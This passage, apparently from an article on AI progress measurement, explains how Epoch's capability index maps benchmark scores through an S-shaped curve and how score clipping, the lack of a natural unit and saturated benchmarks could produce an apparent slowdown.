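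The index relates capability to benchmark scores by an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it. A perfect score would imply unlimited capability, so the calculation has to cut it off slightly below 100. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on where this cutoff is set. The scale also has no natural unit, so a gain from 170 to 180 may not represent the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. An apparent slowdown near the top could therefore come from the scale or the benchmarks. To check for this, an analyst can repeat the test using only benchmarks on which the best models still fail many questions, and see whether d stays negative.
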